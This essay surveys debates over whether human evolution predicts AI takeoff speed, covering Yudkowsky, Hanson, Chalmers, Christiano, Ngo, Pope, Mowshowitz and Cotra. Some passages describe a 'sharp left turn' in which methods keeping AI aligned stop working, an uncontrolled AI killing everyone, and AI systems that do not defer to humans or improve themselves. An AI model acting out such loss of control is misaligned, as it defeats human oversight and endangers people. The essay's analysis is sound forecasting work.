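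He drew a further inference from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection should have favored smaller brains that used less energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so the benefit of extra thinking must have continued to outweigh the energy it used. This establishes the direction of the effect but not its size. The effect may also have ended some time ago, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now.

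Fossil dates can show progress over time, but Yudkowsky's claim is about progress per unit of selection. If selection for intelligence grew stronger, progress could have stayed steady even as each unit of selection produced less. In the Illinois maize, the high-oil line kept gaining fairly steadily while its response to each unit of selection fell steeply. Geneticists know this because the breeders recorded how strongly they selected, but no such record exists for hominids. Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains almost certainly intensified, because hominids competed with each other by intelligence more than, say, scorpions do.

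His answer comes from population genetics. A new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the size of the population. For a population of 500,000 with 25 years to a generation, this gives:

| Fitness advantage | Chance of spreading | Generations needed | Years needed |
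|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 219,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million |

If the mutations that improved hominid brains had become a hundred times less valuable, there would have been almost no time for them to spread. Many mutations can spread at once, but one that helps only in combination with another can't spread this way until the other is common. Yudkowsky thinks this explains why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains after a few hundred thousand generations.

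But the formula constrains only a mutation's reproductive advantage, which depends on both how much intelligence the mutation adds and how many more offspring that intelligence brings. If competition among clever hominids made each increment of intelligence bring ten times as many extra offspring, a mutation could add a tenth as much intelligence and still spread just as fast. Yudkowsky allows that this could have happened where hominids chose the mates who seemed smartest, but he thinks it takes a strained reading of the evidence to conclude that returns fell overall. The evolutionary record is evidence against models in which each step is many times harder than the last, but it isn't enough to distinguish constant returns from moderately falling ones.

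He also argued that if returns had fallen sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, just as many species have evolved poison. This argument is weaker evidence, because the first species to develop technology can prevent others from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction and taken over the niche of the dominant tool user.

### From evolution's returns to an AI system's

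Constant returns to natural selection would not have made evolution accelerate, because mutations stayed random and smarter brains did not improve the process that produced them. In an AI system that does AI research, by contrast, each gain could speed up the next, unless further gains became harder to find just as quickly. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on returns that fall slowly, if at all, which is why he put so much effort into the fossil evidence.

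The argument also needs a link between what is hard for evolution and what is hard for engineers. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because a partly formed wheel is no use to an animal, but an engineer can imagine the finished design and work towards it. Yudkowsky concluded that each stage of intelligence should be easier for engineers to reach than it was for evolution, although evolution had a long head start.

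That still does not determine the pace. The early stages might be vastly easier for engineers than for evolution, and the last stage only slightly easier. Engineers might then take eighty years to build an AI system as capable as *Homo erectus* and ninety more to match *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky granted that this was possible but said it would astonish him, since the two species share most of their brain structure. His confidence depends on engineers building something like an *erectus* brain. He agreed that if they matched its performance by a very different route, the next step could be harder than the fossils suggest. Language models are much closer to that case, because they learn from human writing and never pass through an ape-like stage.

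### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson had already debated this with Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later published the exchange as a book. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for making tools, keeps its improvements to itself, and repeats the process until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan could work.

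The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build ever better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, without ever becoming radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have helped, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which build up slowly in a large community of makers and users.

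Hanson acknowledged that some innovations let one group overtake all others, as when humans displaced chimpanzees, farmers displaced hunters, and industry displaced farming. But he thought success was more evenly spread in the later cases, mainly because information leaked more easily between competitors. Yudkowsky agreed that leaks matter. He noted that chimpanzees fell further behind because they could not acquire hominid genes, whereas China was growing faster than Australia by importing knowledge that others had produced. He thought Engelbart failed because his team's output did not do enough to speed up its next round of work.

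Human evolution gives both Hanson and Yudkowsky some support. Brains grew over about five million years, but farming, science and computers all appeared within roughly the last ten thousand, with no matching growth in brain size. This favours Hanson, because the fastest change came from innovations that people accumulated and shared. But chimpanzees have had just as long since the two lineages split and have built nothing comparable, so something about human brains must have made that accumulation possible, which favours Yudkowsky. He also cites the late rise of technology, arguing that if people achieved so much without being able to redesign their brains, a system that could redesign its own should progress much faster.

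These facts cannot settle how much of humans' advantage over chimpanzees comes from individual brains and how much from culture. Humans are also far more numerous and communicate far better, and any part of the advantage that comes from population or writing cannot be attributed to individual intelligence. Hanson's argument about leaks applies only to whether one project can pull far ahead. AI teams do copy each other's published ideas, which makes such a lead harder to gain, but shared ideas can make the whole field advance faster.

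### Chalmers on methods that people can extend

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers looked for the exact assumptions behind Good's conclusion. He distinguished human-level AI from AI more intelligent than any person, and both from AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

His argument that AI will surpass human level relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If people create human-level AI, he argues, they will use an extendible method and soon extend it to produce AI more intelligent than any person. Given the definition, he needs to defend only the claim that the method will be extendible.

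Some methods of creating human-level intelligence are not extendible, meaning that improving them does not produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is one example. Emulating a brain neuron by neuron is another, since a more accurate copy is no smarter than the original. Artificial evolution and machine learning look more promising because engineers can improve the algorithm or run it for longer. Even if the first human-level AI were an emulated brain, Chalmers expects that it would help people find an extendible method.

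This is plausible, but more rounds of selection help only while the fitness criterion still distinguishes better systems from worse ones. The low-oil maize stopped responding when there was almost no oil left to remove. If people score the candidates, the method may stop being extendible around the point where they can no longer judge which candidate is better. The criterion also affects the kind of system produced. Chalmers warns that systems which evolved by maximising their own reproduction are not especially likely to defer to humans, and suggests selecting for particular kinds of action instead.

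Going far beyond human level requires what he calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

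Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle but finds the thesis plausible. He points out that the difference in design ability between Turing and the average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Hanson's point about accumulated insights applies here too, since Turing drew on the work of many other mathematicians and engineers. Chalmers also concedes that whether progress counts as an explosion depends on how intelligence is measured, because progress that explodes on one measure may not explode on the logarithm of that measure.

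His argument does not require general intelligence, because programming ability could amplify itself if better programmers can build better programmers. Whether ability in science or anything else then improved as quickly would depend on how closely it correlates with programming ability.

### What the existence of human intelligence can show

Chalmers also used evolution as evidence that people can build human-level AI. He argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examined an unstated premise in this argument, that human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. The fact that human intelligence evolved on Earth does not establish this premise.

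Suppose a million planets have life, and two hypotheses seem equally likely. Either intelligence evolves easily and appears on 500,000 of them, or it is hard to evolve and appears on just one. A visitor who picked a planet at random and found intelligent life there would have excellent evidence that intelligence evolves easily, with odds of 500,000 to 1. But under both hypotheses, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the odds stay even for people who observe it on Earth.

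Traits that observers do not need are better evidence. Suppose that echolocation, which bats use to navigate by sound, exists on either 1% or 100% of the planets with intelligent observers. Finding it on Earth raises the probability that it is common from 50% to 99%.

This reasoning uses the Self-Sampling Assumption, which treats a person as a random member of the set of all observers. Under a rival principle, the Self-Indication Assumption, a person's own existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. This restores the odds of 500,000 to 1 for easy intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this preference for more observers can overwhelm almost any contrary evidence, and many people will distrust a principle that leads to such strong conclusions about the world from so little.

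Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, they found some better evidence in other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have all since developed complex learning and tool use, and human evolution did not depend on their doing so. This suggests that evolving fairly clever animals from simple nervous systems was not extremely hard. But the common ancestor may have had an unusually lucky design, or the last stretch to human level may have been the hard part.

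The timing of evolution provides some evidence about that last stretch. Hanson compared evolution to picking several locks within an hour, when the hardest would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where someone opens them all, each of these hard locks takes roughly the same time, about 15 to 20 minutes. Those times are therefore little evidence of how hard each lock was, but the time left at the end limits how many hard locks there are likely to have been. Earth may have up to about a billion habitable years left. If evolution had needed seven extremely improbable steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did.

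From this model, Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step happened in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees split. Yudkowsky argued that this interval is too short to plausibly include even one. His argument works if the wait for the step began with the first hominids, but not if much older animals already had everything the step required. In that case, the improbable change could have come at any time, and people would exist to notice soon afterwards.

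All of this concerns whether human-level AI is feasible. It is only indirect evidence about the speed of later progress, because a process could reach human level and then improve quickly, slowly or not at all.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Shulman and Bostrom also considered whether engineers could reach human-level AI by rerunning evolution on a computer. They estimated that all living animals together have about 10²⁵ neurons. A simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, so fitting a billion years of evolution into one year would take about 10³⁷ operations per second. Their estimates range from 10³¹ with cruder simulated neurons to 10⁴⁴ with more detailed ones. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, and at that rate even the lowest estimate was a century away.

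Engineers would not need to copy evolution so closely. They can select for intelligence directly, with tests that gradually get harder, and use gradient descent instead of random mutation. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, a fact that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later used to challenge readings of the human record like Yudkowsky's. Much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Larger brains were also favored only when their benefits outweighed the extra energy and slower development they required.

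Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation a better aim and a better method would save. They wrote that it might, for all anyone knew, be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. At the rate hardware was then improving, the difference between 5 and 25 orders of magnitude was 134 years of progress.

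## 2018 to 2023: two explanations of humanity's rapid rise

Human technology arrived very late in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees split, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that AI might advance just as suddenly. Between 2018 and 2023, other researchers proposed two explanations for humanity's rapid rise. One is that natural selection began to favour the skills needed for technology only late, and the other is that humans were the first animals to keep and build on much of what each generation learned. Both attribute the speed of the rise to a peculiarity of biological evolution, which AI development need not share.

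### A late change in what selection favoured

Christiano gave the first explanation in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo named this explanation the "changing selection pressures argument" in 2020, according to the wiki page of that name.

Christiano argued that chimpanzees need to do very little tool design, science or teaching to survive. Some simple genetic change might have made them much better at these things, but it would not have spread, because it would have brought the chimpanzees that carried it few extra offspring. Once human ancestors lived in a way that rewarded such skills, natural selection began to favor them and the skills improved quickly.

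A farmer could produce the same pattern. Suppose sheep bred for wool gain 10% in wool per generation, and 1% in leg strength because the two traits share a few genes. If the farmer starts breeding for leg strength instead, it might rise by 10% per generation. Someone who recorded only leg strength would see it improve ten times as fast as before, although it had become no easier to improve.

One objection is that natural selection always favours fitness, and culture has been extremely good for human fitness. Christiano replied that a trait spreads only if it helps now, whatever its effect on descendants a thousand generations later. He added that the benefits of culture go largely to groups, while selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know.

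The traits that make an organism fitter can also change with its environment. When soot blackened English trees in the nineteenth century, dark peppered moths escaped birds more often than light ones did. Suppose the two colours started in equal numbers, and each dark moth left four surviving offspring while each light moth left three. After seven generations, dark moths would make up 88% of the population. If the air then cleared and the advantage reversed, the two colours would return to equal numbers after seven more generations.

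Natural selection can lower a population's average fitness. A bush that evolves a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water. Once every plant has a trunk, they shade one another and spend energy on wood instead of fruit. A breeder or an AI developer, by contrast, can write down a criterion and select by it for years.

Christiano expected developers to select for usefulness throughout, so usefulness should rise smoothly. Abilities that nobody was selecting for might still jump. An AI system at the chimpanzee's stage of development would be nothing like a chimpanzee, because people would have built it to be useful. He granted that something like a change in what is selected for often happens within a single training run, but not across the whole field.

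Smooth progress in this sense could still be very fast. Christiano, who predicted acceleration without a discontinuity, defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year doubling takes 23 years.

He also put a limit on how much the human record could count against his view. If intelligence is inherently jumpy, meaning that it leaps whatever the selection criterion, people should expect a leap like the human one. If intelligence is not jumpy, the leap could still have happened because the criterion changed. Call the probability of a leap in that case p. The human record then multiplies the odds that intelligence is jumpy by at most 1/p. The odds can at most double if p is one half, but they could rise twentyfold if p is one in twenty.

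### Ngo's two tests

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Ngo divided the argument into two questions. He roughly estimated a 50% probability that there were simple changes that would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% probability that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. If the answers are independent, the probability that Christiano is right on both is only 15%. Ngo still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the arguments were speculative and covered few of the factors that matter.

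On the first question, Ngo thought that chimpanzees have fairly good memories and social skills but very little of what culture requires, such as language, imitation and teaching. Even parrots, which can form words, don't have even a simple language of their own. He considered three possible reasons for this.

Ngo gave 45% to the explanation closest to Christiano's argument, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills. A speaker gains nothing without a listener, and listeners may be deceived or fail to return the favour. But many animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar obstacles, often starting among relatives, and Ngo found it hard to see why culture could not have started the same way. He still rated this explanation highest because he could imagine a few thousand years of strong artificial selection giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

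He put a 40% probability on culture being of little use until other abilities are nearly human. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through ten people on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95% the average is twenty people, and at 99% it is a hundred. Steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable quite suddenly, even under a constant criterion, which would weaken Christiano's argument. But the effect may be smoother for culture as a whole, because some skills are easier to copy than others, as fishing is easier than house-building, and each would start to spread widely at a different point.

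The remaining 15% went to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve without other advanced abilities. Infants learn language remarkably well, for example, and they may be able to do so only because many other abilities evolved first. If AI is similar, some abilities could appear quickly once the ones they depend on are in place, even if developers have selected for usefulness all along.

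Ngo's second question was whether developers are any better than evolution at finding what they are missing. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons*. Ngo doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help chimpanzees.

Christiano could reply that sudden jumps are rare in other technologies, as the research group AI Impacts found, even though those fields also overlook good ideas. Ngo answered that AI depends unusually heavily on computing power, which keeps growing. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing adds one point to an existing method's score but would add three to a method nobody has tried. If the two methods start level, the score jumps by 4 points if researchers discover the better one after two such increases, and by 12 if they discover it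 after six. A longer oversight leads to a larger jump when ideas and computing multiply each other's effects in this way, whereas growth in computing smooths progress out when ideas only substitute for it. Ngo thought that AI had probably moved from the second situation towards the first, but he was very unsure.

He also questioned whether developers select AI systems for usefulness. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to predict text, and hoped that the skills this required would be useful for other things. Developers may want a useful system but cannot specify usefulness to the training process, so they select for something easier to measure. Training could then fail to select for an important ability, for much the same reason that natural selection did.

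This is a better objection than the general point about human oversights. Christiano's argument allows for developers missing some simple improvements early, as long as they keep testing for usefulness, so that a weak early version of an important ability earns a higher score and they build on it. People can also work around an AI system's weaknesses, as Ngo acknowledged, which makes a system with uneven abilities more valuable than an animal with uneven abilities. But both points fail if the tests do not detect the weak early version at all.

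### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's essay point by point in September 2021, and the two then debated it live (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky thought that chimpanzees are of little use because their intelligence is not general. Human ancestors evolved by chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power plants. Because natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, he argued, some small change in design must have made humans capable in many fields at once.

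A change in what evolution selected for does not fully explain humanity's rapid rise. Nobody's ancestors had more children because they understood nuclear physics, so selection never shifted to favour that ability, which arose as a by-product of selection for other things. Yudkowsky agreed that developers who select directly for generality should see a somewhat different curve, but he objected to Christiano's further assumption that it would be smooth. Even if evolution was a special case, that does not show that capabilities ordinarily grow smoothly.

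He also rejected the idea that a system with 95% of the technology must have at least a tenth of the effect. Chimpanzees share at least 95% of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. No cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions a year before Bitcoin. In the nuclear chain reaction he had used as a comparison, the reaction dies out when each step multiplies it by 0.999 and grows when the factor is 1.001.

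Christiano answered that if some AI system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, years before. The reactor example is compatible with this. At a factor of 1.001, doubling takes less than twelve hours if a round lasts a minute, but thirteen years if it lasts a week. Crossing the threshold looks sudden only if rounds are short compared with the time developers take to raise the factor, and we can't learn from the human record how long a round takes in AI research.

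Christiano pictured a run-up in which AI systems would at some point double the overall speed of AI research, perhaps double it again six months later, and again three months after that. He thought they would overtake human researchers when the two were contributing about equally, just as cultural evolution overtook biological evolution when it became equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when in hominid history that had happened, and doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress either. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing a fixed task requires, or how good the results are for a fixed budget. In another part of the debate, they discussed measuring how well AI systems make further AI progress without human help. Yudkowsky still expected progress to take off suddenly at some level of this ability, as it had with hominids.

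Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as a break with earlier trends. Christiano thought the jump happened because a large laboratory had entered a field of lone programmers. He expected no such jumps once companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars, because they would already have made the easy improvements. For Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, he suggested that annual revenue would quickly reach some level under $10 million and then double each year. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a huge leap within two years would surprise him much. Christiano complained that a view which allows so many outcomes should get little credit when one of them occurs.

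Part of the difficulty was that Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep even very capable AI from raising economic output much. In his main forecast, the world economy would grow at its usual rate until an uncontrolled AI system killed everyone. Revenue and growth figures can test Christiano's forecast in advance, but they provide little evidence for or against Yudkowsky's.

Both men were less certain than they sound in the argument. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), Yudkowsky accepted GPT-3's abilities as some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), he mentioned one small piece of evidence for Christiano's view and one result that he thought refuted it, if true. The result was that a program called EfficientZero had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, though Yudkowsky said he had trouble finding out how many frames its predecessor had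 needed. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

### What corresponds to what

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. An evolutionary analogy can compare natural selection's search among brains with AI researchers' search among designs and training methods. It can also compare how a brain learns during its lifetime with how a network learns during training, or compare the learners' effects on the world, such as farms and cities in one case and economic output in the other.

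Humanity could have risen rapidly without much change in either the search process or the individual learner. If individuals had long been good at learning for themselves, knowledge could have accumulated suddenly once they began to learn from each other.

The analogies are also better evidence of what is possible than of specific quantities. An African elephant has about 250 billion neurons and a human about 86 billion, so a ranking by neuron count would put the elephant well ahead. Any forecast that applies a number from biology to AI needs a reason why that number should carry over.

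### Learning lost at death

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, predicted a "sharp left turn". He expected that AI systems would suddenly become capable across many fields and that the methods that had kept them doing what people intended would stop working. Soares pointed to humans, whose technological knowledge grew rapidly once it could accumulate in culture instead of genes.

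Natural selection slowly built brains, which then learned new abilities much faster than selection could add them. In training, gradient descent might likewise build a network with its own learning process, which would gain abilities faster than gradient descent could add them.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope accepted the two layers for humans but rejected the comparison with training. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) explains the human rise by what happens to learning when a generation dies:

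| | Other animals | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| During life | Each brain learns in a vast number of small steps | The same |
| At death | What the brain learned disappears | Some of it survives in culture |
| In the next generation | The young inherit slightly different genes and start learning again | They also learn from what earlier generations knew |

Pope estimated the difference by assuming that a brain makes two learning updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years. Each person's brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one update to the species' genes. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning enters culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Once people could pass on knowledge, progress was bound to speed up enormously, even without a sudden improvement in the brain.

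This calculation counts one generation of natural selection as equal to a single brain update. Pope thought this overstated how much selection achieves, since brains probably learn more efficiently. But MacKay calculated that a population which mixes its genes can gain thousands of bits per generation. If selection adds 5,000 bits per generation and each brain update adds one, culture is only about 25 times as fast as selection. Nobody knows how much lasting information a brain update adds, so Pope's figure is better as an illustration than as an estimate. His explanation still works with a much smaller ratio, provided culture was clearly faster.

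In Pope's view, AI training has no comparable waste. Developers spend most of their computing on one large model and use small ones to choose the settings, rather than training billions of networks and discarding everything they learned to keep only a slightly better design. OpenAI, for example, could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing. Researchers have tried methods that run a fast learning process inside a slower one, but Pope thought the results gave no reason to make the inner process even a hundred times larger than the outer. One such method used 10 to 40 times as much computing in the inner process, and later work got about the same performance with almost none.

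Developers do usually discard a model's parameters and train the next one from scratch. Pope answered that each leading model uses several times as much computing as the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used only 11% as much as the newest. Recovering all of that would help far less than culture helped humans. Pope's answer is weaker when growth is slower. If computing only doubles each time, the earlier models together used nearly as much as the newest.

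Pope concluded that human evolution should play no part in forecasts of how fast AI will develop. He compared evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers may have to worry about fuel tanks exploding, but they can't judge that risk from the cars with landmines.

### Replies to Pope

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought this went much too far. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) asks readers to imagine that civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, with people consciously trying to maximise their genetic fitness. Learning of such a history would surely make anyone less worried about sudden changes in AI, so the actual history should make them somewhat more worried. Mowshowitz added that even the exploding cars would be informative if their maker had become the market leader, because they would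 show what successful companies can overlook.

This is correct as a point about evidence, but under Christiano's formula the evidence may be weak. Pope thought that once people could pass on knowledge, a leap was almost certain whether or not intelligence is inherently jumpy. That puts p close to 1, so the human record barely changes the odds. Even if p is only 0.8, the odds rise by at most a quarter. For the human record to change the odds much, Mowshowitz needs a reason to think Pope's explanation is unlikely, and imagining another history does not provide one.

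Mowshowitz also argued that Pope's conditions for a similar event were too strict. A learning process inside an AI system would not need to be a billion times as powerful as the training that produced it, only better at the relevant tasks. Nor would it have to be completely unsupervised. Natural selection still acts on human culture (celibate religious communities, for example, limited their own size), but it has not kept human aims in line with reproduction, and its influence has weakened as cultural change has sped up.

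Other critics challenged the biology, pointing out that animals have many ways to pass on more than genes. Parents teach, the young imitate them, mothers pass on microbes and hormones, and beavers leave dams. In parts of a monkey's frontal and parietal cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another do so, which could provide a high-capacity channel for imitation. If passing on more learning was so valuable and the means already existed, it is odd that no species before humans made full use of them.

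The critics suggested that something else changed first. Fire, larger groups or symbolic speech may have made it worth learning more from others. Or the main limit may have been that people had too little to pass on. If each person who knows a skill teaches it to 0.9 others on average, it reaches about ten people in total and dies out. At 1.1, it can keep spreading, and later learners can improve it. A small change could therefore have started cultural evolution, a new search process that ran much faster than genetic change.

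Most of the animal examples are weak objections to Pope. A young beaver does not learn from a dam how to build a better one, and imitation alone may not convey why a technique works. Pope's argument depends on the claim that other animals rarely improve on what their parents learned, generation after generation, which seems right. His deeper problem is explaining why humans began to do so. Modern children are exceptionally good at learning from others, but thousands of generations of life with culture may have made them so. Similarly, dogs are much friendlier than wolves, but much of that friendliness results from domestication, so it cannot show how domestication began.

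The forecast for AI depends on which explanation is right. If humans merely widened an existing channel, Pope can argue that AI developers have already widened the equivalent channel for AI. If humans crossed a threshold at which ideas began to spread and improve by themselves, AI systems could conceivably cross one too, and nobody knows where that threshold would be.

### Pope's own routes to rapid gains

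Pope thought rapid capability gains were possible. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he named two feedback loops that could cause them. AI systems could contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contributed more than people did. They could also seek out training data that taught them new abilities. To get better at bioengineering, for instance, a system might run and analyse biological experiments much faster than human scientists could.

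He expected both loops to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many thousands of times faster than the last. He also expected narrower gains. In his view, human abilities became broad because science and culture kept supplying knowledge from new fields, and an AI system would also need data from a field to become good at it. Developers could also study early versions of both loops before they became powerful.

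Mowshowitz replied that these are the same mechanisms humans used. AI systems that improve AI training resemble people learning to teach each other, and systems that gather their own training data resemble people who write textbooks. He thought many fast copies of a human-level researcher might well speed up research by orders of magnitude. Even if automation came in stages, he expected the whole transition to take a few years at most, compared with centuries for industry and millennia for farming.

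Pope and Mowshowitz are closer on this point than the titles of their pieces suggest. Pope distinguished a fast takeoff from a sharp left turn, which also requires that methods of control suddenly fail. Mowshowitz mainly argued that the speed alone would be dangerous enough.

In a comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a third route, in which AI systems teach themselves. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved by playing against itself, and mathematicians can make progress by thinking, but language models could not yet do this for long without going wrong. Byrnes expected someone to solve this problem eventually and thought rapid gains might follow.

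Self-teaching of this kind works only where a system can tell its better attempts from its worse ones. The rules of chess determine who won, and a proof checker can reject a faulty proof. Engineering designs and military strategies have no such test. A model trained on its own best-scoring work may improve for a while, but in most fields higher scores eventually stop meaning better work.

Byrnes's point also exposes a gap in Pope's account, which compared evolution only with training, where little is lost. In 2023, if a user explained a new idea to GPT-4, the model did not retain it in a new conversation. What a model learned in use was lost by default, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies, though developers could preserve some of it by training later models on saved conversations. A system that reliably kept what it learned from millions of users would end this loss.

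### Which premises AI can test

AI results cannot show whether chimpanzees were a few mutations away from culture, or whether early humans lacked a way to teach or anything worth teaching. These premises matter here only because they determine how well humanity's rise supports a forecast of AI progress. If Christiano and Pope are right about them, one argument for a sudden jump in AI is much weaker. A jump could still happen for reasons that have no parallel in human evolution.

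Language models provide direct evidence for Christiano's claim that partly general systems are useful. People paid for chatbots that were still unreliable at many things an ordinary adult can do, so general ability was valuable before it reached the human level. This counts against the chimpanzee comparison for the early stages, but it is much weaker evidence about a stage in which AI systems do most of the research, which is where Yudkowsky expected the break.

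Pope's premise about waste would weaken if developers came to use far more computing power on trial runs than on the models they keep, or if systems began to retain and share what they learn in use. Outsiders could in principle check for both changes each year by looking at computing budgets and system design.

Christiano's other premise, that developers select for usefulness all along, depends on how they test their systems. Developers have to decide whether to keep a model before they can observe its full usefulness, so they rely on its scores on tasks that usually last minutes or hours. This selection can fail to reward an ability whose benefits appear only over months, just as natural selection failed to reward teaching in chimpanzees.

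## 2020 to 2026: what short tests can and cannot select for

Tests that last minutes or hours are one reason to call AI training short-sighted. People also call evolution short-sighted, but the term covers three separate limitations.

The first difference is how much of a variant's behaviour counts towards its score. Natural selection acts on an organism's whole life, though only weakly on late effects, such as a disease that strikes people after they have had their children. An AI developer usually scores one answer or one task.

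A selection process can also be short-sighted because it cannot plan across generations. Natural selection is entirely short-sighted in this way, since a trait spreads only if it helps now. Developers can plan, and they may keep a design that loses to its rivals at small scale because the trend suggests it will win at a larger one.

Finally, real-world consequences can take a long time to reach whoever decides what to keep. Suppose an AI system drafts a contract in ten minutes, and a gap in one clause costs the client a lot of money three years later. Even a lawyer who watched the system draft the whole contract would not have seen that loss. In nature, such consequences eventually affect how many descendants survive, but in AI development they affect the next model only if someone traces them back to the model that caused them.

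### Cotra's effective horizon length

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Her estimate depended heavily on how slow feedback would be. She measured this by the "effective horizon length", the average amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to a model made it better or worse. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* compares balancing a pole, which gives feedback in under a second, with running a company, where feedback takes months or years, a difference of up to eight orders of magnitude.

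Her formula was:

Training computation = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and doubling it doubles the computation. P is the number of parameters, and KP^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size, with K and α estimated from earlier training runs.

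Cotra's example was a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She gave it 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ operations per subjective second. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, it needs about 65 billion data points. If each data point lasts a subjective hour, training takes 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or about $230 million at her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. If each lasts a subjective year, training costs about $2 trillion.

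For transformative AI, she considered three ranges:

| Case | Effective horizon length | Median horizon | Median training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ operations |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ operations |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ operations |

The argument for the long case came from evolution. Models trained by gradient descent need far more practice than people do. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while human professionals train for a few years. Cotra therefore thought a transformative model would probably have to develop a better way of learning during its training, as animals had over hundreds of millions of generations. Those generations lasted months or years on average, and if natural selection needed that long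 to separate good learners from slightly worse ones, AI training might too. The upper limit of 32 years is longer than people in ancestral conditions took to grow up and have children.

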